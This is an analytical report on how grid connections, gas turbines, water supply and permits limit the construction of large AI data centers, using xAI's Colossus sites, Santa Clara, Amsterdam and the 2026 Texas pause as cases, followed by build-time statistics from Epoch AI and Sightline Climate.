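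The warehouse had neither turbines nor its own substation when SemiAnalysis examined it. In May 2025 the Memphis chamber of commerce had said that the project would have no turbines in the city, where the first set had caused protests. xAI instead bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line, and installed rented turbines there. Power lines carry the electricity to Memphis. By September 2025 seven 35 MW turbines were running, for a total of 245 MW.

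The turbine fleet then grew quickly. It had 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported 59, based on regulators' emails. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the state counted 69 later that month, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 MW.

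An outside auditor who treated Solaris's published schedule as the limit would have greatly underestimated how much turbine capacity xAI could get. In 2025 Solaris expected to have just over 1.1 GW of turbines running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including those at the first site. Southaven alone passed that total about a year early. Solaris was renting extra turbines from other companies at short notice, and xAI may also have used other suppliers.

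The grid connection came at the end of November 2026. Skidmore reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility for the region, confirmed the connection but not its capacity. Musk said it would supply almost another gigawatt. xAI got the connection nearly 21 months after buying the warehouse, much sooner than the four to five years that Ghosh and colleagues allow. By then, Colossus 2 had been computing for 13 months, according to Epoch AI's dates. xAI plans to use the new supply to open two more buildings and bring the site to 1.7 GW.

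### Disputed capacity

Musk claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI estimated at the time that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. Most of the figures below measure different things, so they are hard to compare.

| Date | Figure | Given by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 200 MW | Ontiveros and colleagues | Cooling |
| October 2025 | 280,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI | Computing capacity |
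| January 2026 | 1 GW | Musk | Basis unclear |
| January 2026 | About 350 MW | Epoch AI | Cooling |
| April 2026 | 560,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI | Computing capacity |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | SpaceX, reported by Heffernan | Rated draw of installed chips, both Colossus sites |
| September 2026 | About 946 MW | Epoch AI | IT power |

The chip count gives a rough check on the January claim. Epoch AI's later figures for the site, 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, work out to 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 280,000 that Epoch AI still listed in mid-January would draw about 240 MW, which is roughly a quarter of a gigawatt and well within 350 MW of cooling. Musk may have been counting equipment on order or the planned size of the site. If he meant working capacity, the claim was at least several months early, since the April count implies only about 480 MW.

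SpaceX told investors that its "nameplate compute draw" was 1.4 GW at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier. It calculates this figure from the chips it has installed, so the total can include chips that aren't yet running. Skidmore notes the same problem with Musk's claims for the Memphis area, where it is unclear how many of the installed chips have power.

### Complaints, permits and lawsuits

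Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and can aggravate asthma and other lung diseases. In areas that meet federal air standards, the Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before building a plant that could emit 250 tons or more of such a pollutant a year, and to fit the best available pollution controls. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a Mississippi federal court on 14 April, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI broke this rule by installing 27 turbines at Southaven without a permit between August and December 2025. It estimates that together they could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. As the fleet grew, the NAACP raised its estimate to more than 5,000 tons. It wants the court to shut the plant until it has permits, require pollution controls and fine the company for each day of violation.

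Neighbours also complain about noise. Gaffney describes a droning sound like an aircraft taking off, audible inside nearby houses despite a $7 million sound wall. A separate group of residents is suing for nuisance, negligence and emotional distress, according to MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026).

The company replies that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026). *SpaceX rimuoverà le 69 turbine temporanee del data center IA Colossus* (2026), an Italian news article, reports that the company also promised to fit the temporary turbines with catalytic systems that turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, and to install silencers and noise barriers. These measures could reduce the harm, but they don't settle whether the company needed a permit. A plant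 can require one even if the air around it meets federal standards.

Much of the legal dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer is "mobile". In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI it could run the turbines for up to 12 months without air permits because they were mobile and temporary. The department still says the turbines comply with state rules. The NAACP cites the federal emission standard for turbines, which treats a machine as stationary if it doesn't move while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also contradicted the company's position in January 2026.

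In June, however, another part of the federal government took the company's side. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The department argued that the lawsuit threatened national security because the Pentagon uses xAI's models, and that permits were a matter for Mississippi. The state made a similar argument about its own authority, Hardiman reports in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

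Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts to stop the case. On 19 October 2026 she let the Justice Department join but ruled that the government could not end a citizens' lawsuit on its own. On 30 October she denied xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan and that the NAACP has the right to sue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not yet decided whether the company must stop the turbines or pay penalties. As of 30 October, she also had not ruled on the request for an order before the trial, which the NAACP made on 6 May in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

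xAI did apply for a permit for a permanent plant at Southaven, with 41 different turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW. Mississippi approved it in March 2026 after more than seven months. A department spokesperson said that the draft permit met all legal and technical requirements, according to HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026), while the SELC called the review rushed. Opponents appealed, and the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, as Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports.

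Under an agreement with the state, xAI must remove all 69 temporary turbines between August 2026 and July 2027. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the permanent turbines are late and that the state has allowed some of the temporary ones to run for five more months. The delay may come from the manufacturer, the construction work or the permit. xAI has avoided the long wait for a permanent power plant only by running a temporary one.

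### Which steps others could repeat

At both sites, xAI replaced the slow parts of a normal project with things that already existed. The usual lead times below come from Ghosh and colleagues for the substation and grid, Newkirk and colleagues for the gas plant, SemiAnalysis for the building, and Southaven's permanent plant for the permit.

| Step | Usual lead time | What xAI did | What another builder would need |
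|---|---|---|---|
| Building and cooling | 15 months for about 200 MW | Converted a factory and a warehouse | A large empty building with access to gas |
| Substation and grid connection | 36–52 months for main transformers; 48–60 for the connection | Started with a small supply or none and connected later | Enough on-site generation to cover the wait |
| Generation | About 48 months for a new gas plant | Rented turbines | Rental turbines that nobody else has reserved |
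| Air permit | More than seven months | Ran turbines first under exemptions | A willing regulator and no court order against it |

Other companies can convert old buildings, and xAI found two suitable ones in the same city. But good sites are still limited, because an empty warehouse is much less useful without a gas pipeline nearby. xAI also had advantages that few others share, such as a sister company with spare chips.

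Rental turbines are a tighter limit. In 2025 xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book (1,140 of 1,700 MW). Ontiveros and colleagues put the capacity still available at about 425 MW, enough for three sites the size of the first Colossus (140 MW), and they expected xAI to take much of that too. Solaris is only one supplier, and rental companies can order more machines. But those orders join the same queues other developers face, so the first company to rent on this scale has a large advantage over later ones.

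Running turbines without a permit is the hardest step to recommend to other developers. Judge Brown's ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but a developer who relies on the same exemption now has to consider it along with the EPA's position. If xAI had waited for the March 2026 permit before running anything at Southaven, and if temporary turbines had needed the same seven months as permanent ones, Colossus 2 could have started only about five months later than it did, still more than eight months before the grid connection. The effect would have been much larger at the first site, because seven months is nearly twice the 122 days that Musk claimed for the whole project.

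A permit that takes seven months may not delay a builder who has to order new turbines. Ghosh and colleagues give a wait of 18 to 24 months for small models, so the permit could arrive long before the turbines. The permit holds up the project only when turbines are available almost immediately, as they were for xAI.

SpaceX now plans to repeat the method on a far larger scale. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that the company has 3.6 GW under construction and is aiming for about 13 GW in 2027. They believe the target is possible and say that many readers called an earlier target of 10 GW impossible. Success would show that the approach works at ten times the size of Colossus 2, but only for the same company with the same access to money and suppliers.

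### What one case can show

Colossus disproves the claim that no company could power a cluster of over 100 MW within a year, and would do so even if xAI had taken twice as long as Musk says. Milder objections held up better at the same sites. The grid was too slow for xAI's schedule both times, as a sceptic would have predicted. The method was probably expensive too, since CSIS reported that power from mobile generators has a high cost, and at Southaven xAI is paying for a temporary set of turbines and then a permanent one.

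Colossus is a poor guide to how long a typical developer waits for power, because it became famous for its speed. People could still cite it even if only one developer in a hundred could do what xAI did. Colossus 2 adds less evidence than an independent example would, because it had the same owner, the same turbine supplier and a site in the same city.

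## Sites where power, water or permission caused delay

xAI could open both Colossus sites early because it did not wait for the grid. Most developers do wait for at least part of their supply, and some have finished a building years before the utility could power it. Others have found that the local waterworks was too small, or lost months to a government order when their equipment was ready. In each case a site opens late, but a constraint audit could have predicted only some of these delays.

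### How a large site gets a grid connection

The developer sends the utility or grid operator a request with the site's location, maximum demand and start date. Engineers then carry out a system impact study. They add the site to a computer model of the grid at the hour of highest demand, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. Many developers drop out when they see the price. For those who continue, the engineers work out how to connect the site physically and quote a second price. A developer who accepts it signs an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building. Finally, after a series of tests, the operator allows the site to draw power, which is called energisation.

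Power plants have a separate queue from data centers but go through similar steps. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signing was 34 months. The 55-month and 34-month medians may cover different plants, but they suggest that more than half of the wait comes before work on the upgrades starts. For data centers, *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts construction of the building at 18 to 36 months and the grid operator's side at 5 to 10 years.

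Some of the study time is spent repeating earlier studies. Suppose that three developers each ask for 300 MW from a line with 500 MW to spare. The first request fits. The second would overload the line, so the engineers conclude that a new one is needed and assume it will exist when they study the third. If the second developer withdraws, they have to study the third request again, and the third developer may now have to pay for the new line. This happens often, because developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. In an extreme case that Works in Progress describes, a new study raised a wind farm's share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running.

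Operators usually take requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers apply early and in several places. In October 2025, data centers had pending requests for 143.5 GW from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. The highest demand ERCOT has served is 85.9 GW. By August 2026 all requests came to 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Data center requests had roughly tripled in ten months. Most of these sites will probably never be built, but engineers can't easily tell which. ERCOT vice president Jeff Billo admitted that the old process "was not designed for the volume" of requests, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT decided to study projects in groups instead,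 starting with Batch Zero. One withdrawal matters less in a group study because the other projects share the cost of the upgrades.

A rich developer can't simply pay to connect sooner. Regulators set the order of the queue, so places near the front are not for sale, although Works in Progress argues that operators should auction some. The grid upgrades may be many miles from the site and serve other customers too, and the utility needs land and environmental approvals for them. Some steps follow a fixed calendar. ERCOT (2026) checks four times a year whether the grid would stay stable with new large sites, and a site can't draw power until it has been through one of these checks. Developers with sites in the August 2026 round expected power in the first quarter of 2027, and those in the November round expected it in the second. Missing a deadline by a week can therefore delay a site by three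 months.

Developers cause some of the delay themselves. ERCOT asks for a technical model of how each site's demand will behave. Of the 290 models it had reviewed, only about 18% were acceptable at the first attempt. A developer whose model is not acceptable has 24 days to correct it or lose its place in the batch.

Money is more useful for avoiding the wait. A developer can generate its own power, as xAI did, or in some regions connect before the upgrades are ready if it agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. It can also build where the wait is shorter. Song and colleagues list lead times of two and a half years in Dallas, five in Atlanta, seven in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam and Tokyo.

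### Finished buildings without power in Santa Clara

The clearest examples of finished buildings left waiting for grid power are in Santa Clara, California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data center landlords, applied in 2019 to build a four-storey data center there for 48 MW of computing equipment. Six years later it was still an empty shell, according to *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025). A nearby 48 MW building, for which the developer Stack Infrastructure sought planning approval in 2021, was also empty. The city's utility, Silicon Valley Power, was carrying out a $450 million upgrade that it expected to finish in 2028.

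These accounts don't give either company's original opening date, so the length of the delays is uncertain. Digital Realty's spokesman said that three years is a normal wait for electricity in most of the United States. By that standard, the building should have had power in about 2022. It was roughly three years late when Gittelsohn and Ma reported on it, and it will be about six years late if it has to wait for the whole upgrade. The company was working to get the remaining power sooner, by the end of 2025. The following June, the Los Angeles Times' *The other anti-data center movement* (2026) still reported empty new data centers in Silicon Valley, without naming them.

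The cause was mainly physical. Silicon Valley Power lacked the network capacity to serve the customers it had already agreed to supply, and it stopped accepting new data center applications in 2023, according to KTVU's *SF approves 45-day data center moratorium*. An auditor who compared the utility's deliverable power with the two buildings' demand would have predicted the problem.

But a power shortage may not fully explain Stack's case, despite the headlines. Its brochure offered 12 MW "available for immediate lease", with room to grow to 48 MW. If that was accurate, the shortage explains the missing 36 MW but not why the first 12 MW sat unused. Stack may not have found a tenant, and it declined to discuss the subject. It expected new power through 2027.

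Digital Realty also built the shell before it had electricity. GovTech, a news site on public-sector technology, reports that there was no equipment inside. Digital Realty spends an average of $13.3 million per megawatt on a complete American data center, and 20–25% of that goes to the shell. At that rate, a shell for 48 MW would cost about $130–160 million, or more at Silicon Valley prices. That is a lot of money to leave idle, but far less than a hall full of unused chips would cost. A developer who expects a long wait may reasonably build the shell first to be ready when the power comes.

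Idle chips would be stronger evidence that power was holding back AI. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon Valley data centers totalling nearly 100MW could 'sit empty for years'* mentions that Microsoft had AI chips it could not run for lack of power, which fits what CSIS reported about the largest cloud companies in 2025. But without the site, the megawatts involved or the length of the delay, we cannot tell how much computing Microsoft lost, or whether the utility or Microsoft's own construction was late.

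### Amsterdam's pause

Song and colleagues report that Amsterdam has paused new data center projects because the grid doesn't have enough capacity for large new loads. The projects did not yet have a construction date. The city has 850 MW of data centers in operation and only 250 MW planned. Virginia also has a long wait, but developers there plan 37,500 MW on top of 11,300 MW in operation.

Amsterdam's data centers may still have to wait for power even if grid capacity grows, because since January 2026 the Netherlands has given priority to connections with a high social value, such as homes, hospitals, schools and military sites. An audit of the local grid would have predicted the shortage, but not which users would go without a connection. That was a political choice, and a government more eager for data centers could have chosen differently.

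Ireland's grid operator has ended its pause on new applications, but since December 2025 data centers of roughly 10 MW or more have had to provide generation on site or nearby. Developers who can pay for a power plant can build there again, so the objection is now mostly about cost.

### When the water supply is too small

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, and they need the most on the hottest days. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, report that a data center's use on its peak day can be 6 to more than 30 times its average, against 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers. A site that averages one million litres a day and peaks at ten times that needs a system that can deliver ten million, while other customers with the same average would need about two million. The treatment plant and the pipes limit how much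 water can reach customers in a day, even when the reservoir is full.

An audit based on annual water use can miss a local shortage. Akinade and colleagues compared the peak cooling water demand of ten American sites with the peak capacity of the utilities that serve them. Demand ranged from 0.2% to 134% of capacity. At 134%, the utility could not meet the data center's peak demand even if it had no other customers.

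Lebanon, Indiana, is expanding its water system in phases for a Meta campus, which will not have its full supply for about six years. Meta can open part of the campus with the water available and add the rest as the supply grows, so the wait doesn't prove that the campus will open late. Sceptics would be right to say that Lebanon could not provide the full amount at once, but to claim that the campus could not open for six years, they would need to show that it had no other way to cool its first buildings.

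Developers can often meet an objection by changing the design. Google planned a data center in Uruguay that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. The country's worst drought in seven decades and public protests led Google to switch to air cooling, but did not stop the project. Air cooling usually uses more electricity, however, which leaves less for computing where the site's power supply is fixed.

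Akinade and colleagues calculate that the river flow available to Phoenix, Arizona, in a drought could support at most 175 MW of computing, and they call further growth there impractical without desalination or water from another river basin. Yet a property analyst told the Los Angeles Times that Phoenix is among the places now serving California's demand. Streamflow is a useful measure of environmental strain, but it's a poor guide to how much can be built where developers can use other cooling methods or water sources.

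A utility authority near Detroit suspended water supply to one data center for 12 months. Song and colleagues cite this as an example of friction with local residents, not of insufficient treatment capacity. Comparing pipe capacity with demand would not have predicted the suspension.

### The Texas pause of August 2026

Texas had been one of the easiest places in the country to connect a data center. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center in the connection process before any more could go ahead. He cited the 474 GW of requests as a danger to the grid. The more immediate reason, according to his letter, published by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), was that some data centers had not answered a state survey about their power and water use.

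ERCOT stopped approving energisation for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen sites were waiting only for that approval. Their combined peak demand was 6,608 MW, but they would reach it over five years, so the halt probably delayed much less than that in 2026. ERCOT also paused work on Batch Zero. That group has about 300 projects, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, and the law firm Bracewell (2026) put their total request at about 205 GW.

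The pause had several exemptions:

- Sites of 25 to 75 MW could still connect. In April there were 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of this size in the queue, with a total of 8,766 MW.
- Factories and other large customers that were not data centers or cryptocurrency mines could still receive approval.
- Sites in about 50 Texas counties are outside ERCOT's grid, and sites that run entirely on their own power don't need its approval. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) judged that both groups might escape the order.

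The last exemption became less useful on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centers as well. A developer with its own gas plant could avoid ERCOT but still needed an air permit, so the second order probably closed that route for about eight weeks. In October, however, campaigners found that the regulator's automated system was still clearing some construction permits. The regulator suspended those permits and shut the system down.

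Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on new data centers. Ten days later his office told the environmental regulator that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centers affect communities, and the regulator resumed work on data center permits. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX has since received an air permit for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site in South Texas.

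The decision covered only environmental permits, though Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* treated it as the end of the whole freeze. ERCOT had tied its grid approvals to a separate check of whether the Batch Zero projects were genuine. It planned to file the results of both reviews on 10 December, and the utility commission was to discuss them a week later, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. If approvals restart on 17 December, a site that was ready on the day of the order will have lost four and a half months. The delay could become much longer after Hinojosa takes office in January. An environmental policy analyst told Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) that Hinojosa could extend the moratorium largely on her own authority.

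The pause is weak support for a physical-constraint objection, even though Abbott justified it partly by the strain on the grid. The 17 sites had already passed ERCOT's technical studies and were waiting because of a political order, in an election year when many voters opposed data centers. The delay would not have been predictable from checks of transformers and power lines. The review may help some developers, since ERCOT will remove projects that fail its checks or don't respond, and fewer speculative projects would leave more room for the rest.

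### Which delays an audit could have predicted

Other projects have stopped without any finding that power or water was unavailable. Imperial County, California, blocked a planned 330 MW site with a moratorium in June 2026, and Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after public protests. In Oregon, by contrast, Amazon has complained that a utility refused to supply enough power for four of its data centers. This would be evidence of a shortage if proven, but it is only Amazon's side of the dispute.

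| Site or area | Expected timing | What happened | Capacity | Main cause | Could a physical audit have predicted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Realty, Santa Clara | About 2022, with a normal three-year wait | Awaiting full power in late 2025; utility upgrade due in 2028 | 48 MW | Local grid capacity | Yes |
| Stack, Santa Clara | Sought approval in 2021 | Empty in late 2025; new power through 2027 | 48 MW, of which 12 MW was on offer | Local grid capacity, perhaps also a lack of tenants | Yes, for 36 MW |
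| Amsterdam | No date for new projects | Pause; ten-year lead time | 250 MW planned | Grid capacity, then rules on who comes first | Yes, except for the order of priority |
| Meta, Lebanon | Opening date not stated | Full water supply after about six years | Not stated | Water treatment and pipes | Yes, for full supply but not for opening |
| 17 sites in Texas | Power by the end of 2026 | Approvals paused from August, at least until December | 6,608 MW over five years | State order | No |
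| Imperial County | Opening date not stated | Blocked in June 2026 | 330 MW | Local moratorium | No |

The Texas order delayed the most capacity but had the least physical cause. Counting every late megawatt as a success for the sceptics would give it far more weight than the buildings in Santa Clara, although only Santa Clara shows that a utility could not deliver power. The order still matters for forecasting when sites will open, but it belongs in an estimate of political risk, separate from the audit, because a new government can end a moratorium in a day, while a substation takes much longer to build.

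Physical shortages and political opposition can be hard to separate as causes of delay. People often oppose data centers because they fear higher bills, blackouts or dry wells, and a shortage can lead to a ban before any data center goes without power. An auditor who finds that local supply is tight, even if just sufficient, so has reason to expect political trouble too.

### Moving the work to another site

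A delayed site delays a company only if the company has nowhere else to put the work. Andrew Batson of the property firm JLL told the Los Angeles Times that neighbouring states serve almost all of California's data center demand. Digital Realty owns more than 300 data centers, so one empty building in Santa Clara has little effect on its total capacity. Some customers, such as high-frequency traders and operators of self-driving cars, need data centers nearby because they can't tolerate long-distance delays, and some need responses within microseconds. AI models can be trained far from their users.

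The same shift appears across North America, where JLL counted more than 66 GW of data centers under construction in mid-2026, 77% of it in new markets, according to Network World's *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%*. The two Santa Clara buildings together equal about 0.15% of that 66 GW.

Moving also takes time, since the developer needs new land, new permits and often a place in another queue. Only 1% of existing space is vacant, so a company can't count on renting a replacement, and many customers are signing contracts for buildings that will open in 2028. West Texas has gained more than any other area from the move to new markets, so a long moratorium there would both delay local projects and remove the best fallback for developers who had already left more crowded grids.

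## Build times and delays across many projects

Measuring how often projects open late requires tracking many of them, since a single site can only show what is possible or that a particular utility fell short. Epoch AI monitors the largest AI data centers through satellite images and has found that they are growing very quickly. Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm, tracks the large data centers that developers have announced, and it expected 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 not to open that year. These findings seem to conflict mainly because they cover different sets of projects.

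### How Epoch AI dates a site

Epoch AI looks for three milestones at each site:

- **Construction start:** land clearing becomes visible, or local permits show that work has begun.
- **First operation:** documents or images give the first sign of a working site.
- **1 GW:** the facility power of the whole campus reaches a gigawatt, even if some buildings are unfinished.

Satellite images show a data center's roof but not the computers under it, so Epoch AI usually dates first operation to 150 days after the roof is finished. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits to see that equipment before dating first operation.

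They estimate a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure.

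Other estimates are less certain. The same equipment can remove more or less heat depending on how fast its fans run, so the true cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large. Where it could compare them, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those from other methods, such as counting chips. Some of that agreement is expected because the researchers tuned the model on the same reference data. They also once mistook air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW for a single building, which was clearly too much for its size.

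Epoch AI believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The largest site's power doubles about every ten months, so an error of a factor of 1.4 equals about five months of growth, and a factor of two equals about ten. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right, but the date when a site passed 1 GW could be wrong by months.

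### Build times at the largest sites

In November 2025 Epoch AI reported that the sites it followed take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. Some of those times were projections, including xAI's 12 months for Colossus 2. Epoch AI also gave the month in 2026 when each of five sites would probably pass 1 GW. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later record of each site's growth and its totals from the end of November 2026, converted to facility power where necessary.

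| Site | First operation | Forecast date for 1 GW | 1 GW reached | Time from construction start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | About 2 years |
| Colossus 2 | October 2025 | February 2026 | About July 2026, by projection | About 16 months |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | By October 2025 | March 2026, borderline | Not yet; about 0.8 GW | |
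| Meta, Prometheus | October 2025 | May 2026 | Not yet; about 0.8 GW | |
| Stargate, Abilene | September 2025 | July 2026 | By November 2026 | About 2.5 years |

*OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, also dates New Carlisle's first gigawatt to March 2026, based on the firm's own satellite analysis. The date for Colossus 2 is less certain, because Epoch AI projected it in June and its November estimates show only that the site had passed 1 GW by then.

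None of the five sites reached 1 GW in the forecast month. Going by these dates, three were two to five months late, and the other two were still below 1 GW at the end of November. Either of those two could be above 1 GW if its power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, and Epoch AI had warned that Fayetteville would be borderline. Prometheus looks more clearly delayed. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have a million H100-equivalents by October, but at the end of November Epoch AI listed 770,000, about the same as in late May. Either the site stopped growing for six months or Epoch AI revised its estimate.

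Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was also delayed. In 2025 Epoch AI expected its first phase in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. The first phase was working by mid-April, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts completion in the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later than the earlier forecast.

These sites were still built very quickly by ordinary standards. Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in less time than many developers wait for a grid study. A site can be built quickly and still be late, because delay depends on the announced date as well as the speed of construction.

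*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a smaller project in New Jersey, where the developer DataOne planned to deliver a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, which SemiAnalysis calls very fast for the industry. A count of late projects would still include it, although a developer who had promised the same building in 12 months would have been early.

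### How quickly the record grows

The largest data center in August 2024 was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The first Colossus site passed it in September with 100,000. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record since, and Colossus 2 now holds it. By the end of November, Epoch AI credited Colossus 2 with 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about a third more computing capacity than in its previous estimate.

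According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months. The November figure fits this rate, since growing from 100,000 to 1.475 million in 27 months takes just under four doublings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power doubles more slowly, every ten months. In a year, the computing record grows about 3.3-fold and the power record about 2.3-fold. The difference comes from newer chips, which do more work per watt. By these figures, computing per watt at the largest site improves by about 40% a year.

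Converting a forecast of computing into power requires allowing for that improvement in energy efficiency. A forecast that the largest site will have ten times as much computing in two years implies that it will need about five times as much power. A sceptic who assumed ten times the power would overestimate demand by a factor of about two, and so be more likely to predict a shortage.

The record is also a poor measure of delays because it tracks only the largest site at any time. When Prometheus stopped growing in Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle and then Colossus 2 became the largest site, and the trend hardly changed. With several companies competing to build the largest site, all but one could be late without lowering the record.

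Fewer sites may be able to fill such a gap in 2027. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. Epoch AI's June projections put Google's Goodnight site in Texas at 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 3.7 million in January 2028. On the seven-month trend, the record would be about 4 million in October and more than 5 million in January. Unless companies speed up their plans or expand existing sites further, the record will fall somewhat behind the trend even if every project opens on time.

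### Sightline Climate's count

Sightline Climate's February 2026 *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) covers 777 data centers of more than 50 MW each that developers have announced since 2024. Together they would have a capacity of 190 GW.

Developers had planned to open 110 of these projects in 2025. OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) reports that Sightline Climate found 26% were delayed and that developers had quietly changed the opening dates of another 10%. That is about 29 delayed projects and 11 with revised dates, leaving about 70 not recorded as late. However, Wang's own summary describes the 26% as a share of capacity, which could be quite different from the share of projects because a few projects are enormous. One planned campus in New Mexico has a capacity of 7 GW, as much as 140 projects of 50 MW.

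Developers planned about 140 projects for 2026, totaling at least 16 GW. In February, about 5 GW was under construction, and Wang found no visible work on the other 11 GW. Such projects usually take 12 to 18 months to build. Wang wrote that, given the delays of 2025, it would not be surprising if 30–50% of the capacity planned for 2026 were also late.

This forecast is fairly loose. A project that broke ground in late February would normally open between February and August 2027, so Wang's figures, read strictly, would make all 11 GW, or 69% of the total, late. The lower forecast makes sense only if some projects were further along than they looked or builders could work much faster than usual. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that, according to the outlook, the missing capacity could still open in 2026, but only with "dramatic acceleration".

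Wang also had a reason to expect more delays than in 2025. In Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026), she said that developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the worst shortages of labour and equipment. If those projects struggled, later ones would probably struggle more.

In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported figures from a firm called Currence that are almost certainly the same ones as in the February outlook. Both list 777 projects, 16 GW planned and 5 GW under construction, though some projects must have started or finished in the five months between them. The July figures therefore can't be used to judge how 2026 turned out. Testing the forecast will require counting how many of the 140 projects opened by the end of December.

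### Headlines and gigawatt totals

Some news reports presented Sightline Climate's forecast as something that had already happened. KSST Radio's *Half of Planned U.S. Data Centers for 2026 Delayed or Canceled* (2026) appeared in April, with more than eight months of the year left, and its headline stated the top of the forecast range as fact. In February, *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) had opened with the bottom of the range, saying that about a third of the sites would be delayed or might never open.

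In *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, Sims (2026) applied the worldwide forecast to the United States. Sims also wrote that only about half of recent projects were meeting their targets, but Sightline Climate's figures for 2025 imply about 64%. The word "canceled" is also misleading, because Latitude Media reports that Sightline Climate had counted nine cancellations in all, so a project that missed its date was much more likely to be delayed than canceled.

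The gigawatt totals in these reports cover different regions, years and stages of construction:

| Capacity | What it counts | Region | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 GW | Large projects announced since 2024, with any opening date | World | Wang |
| 16 GW | Projects planned for 2026 | World | Wang |
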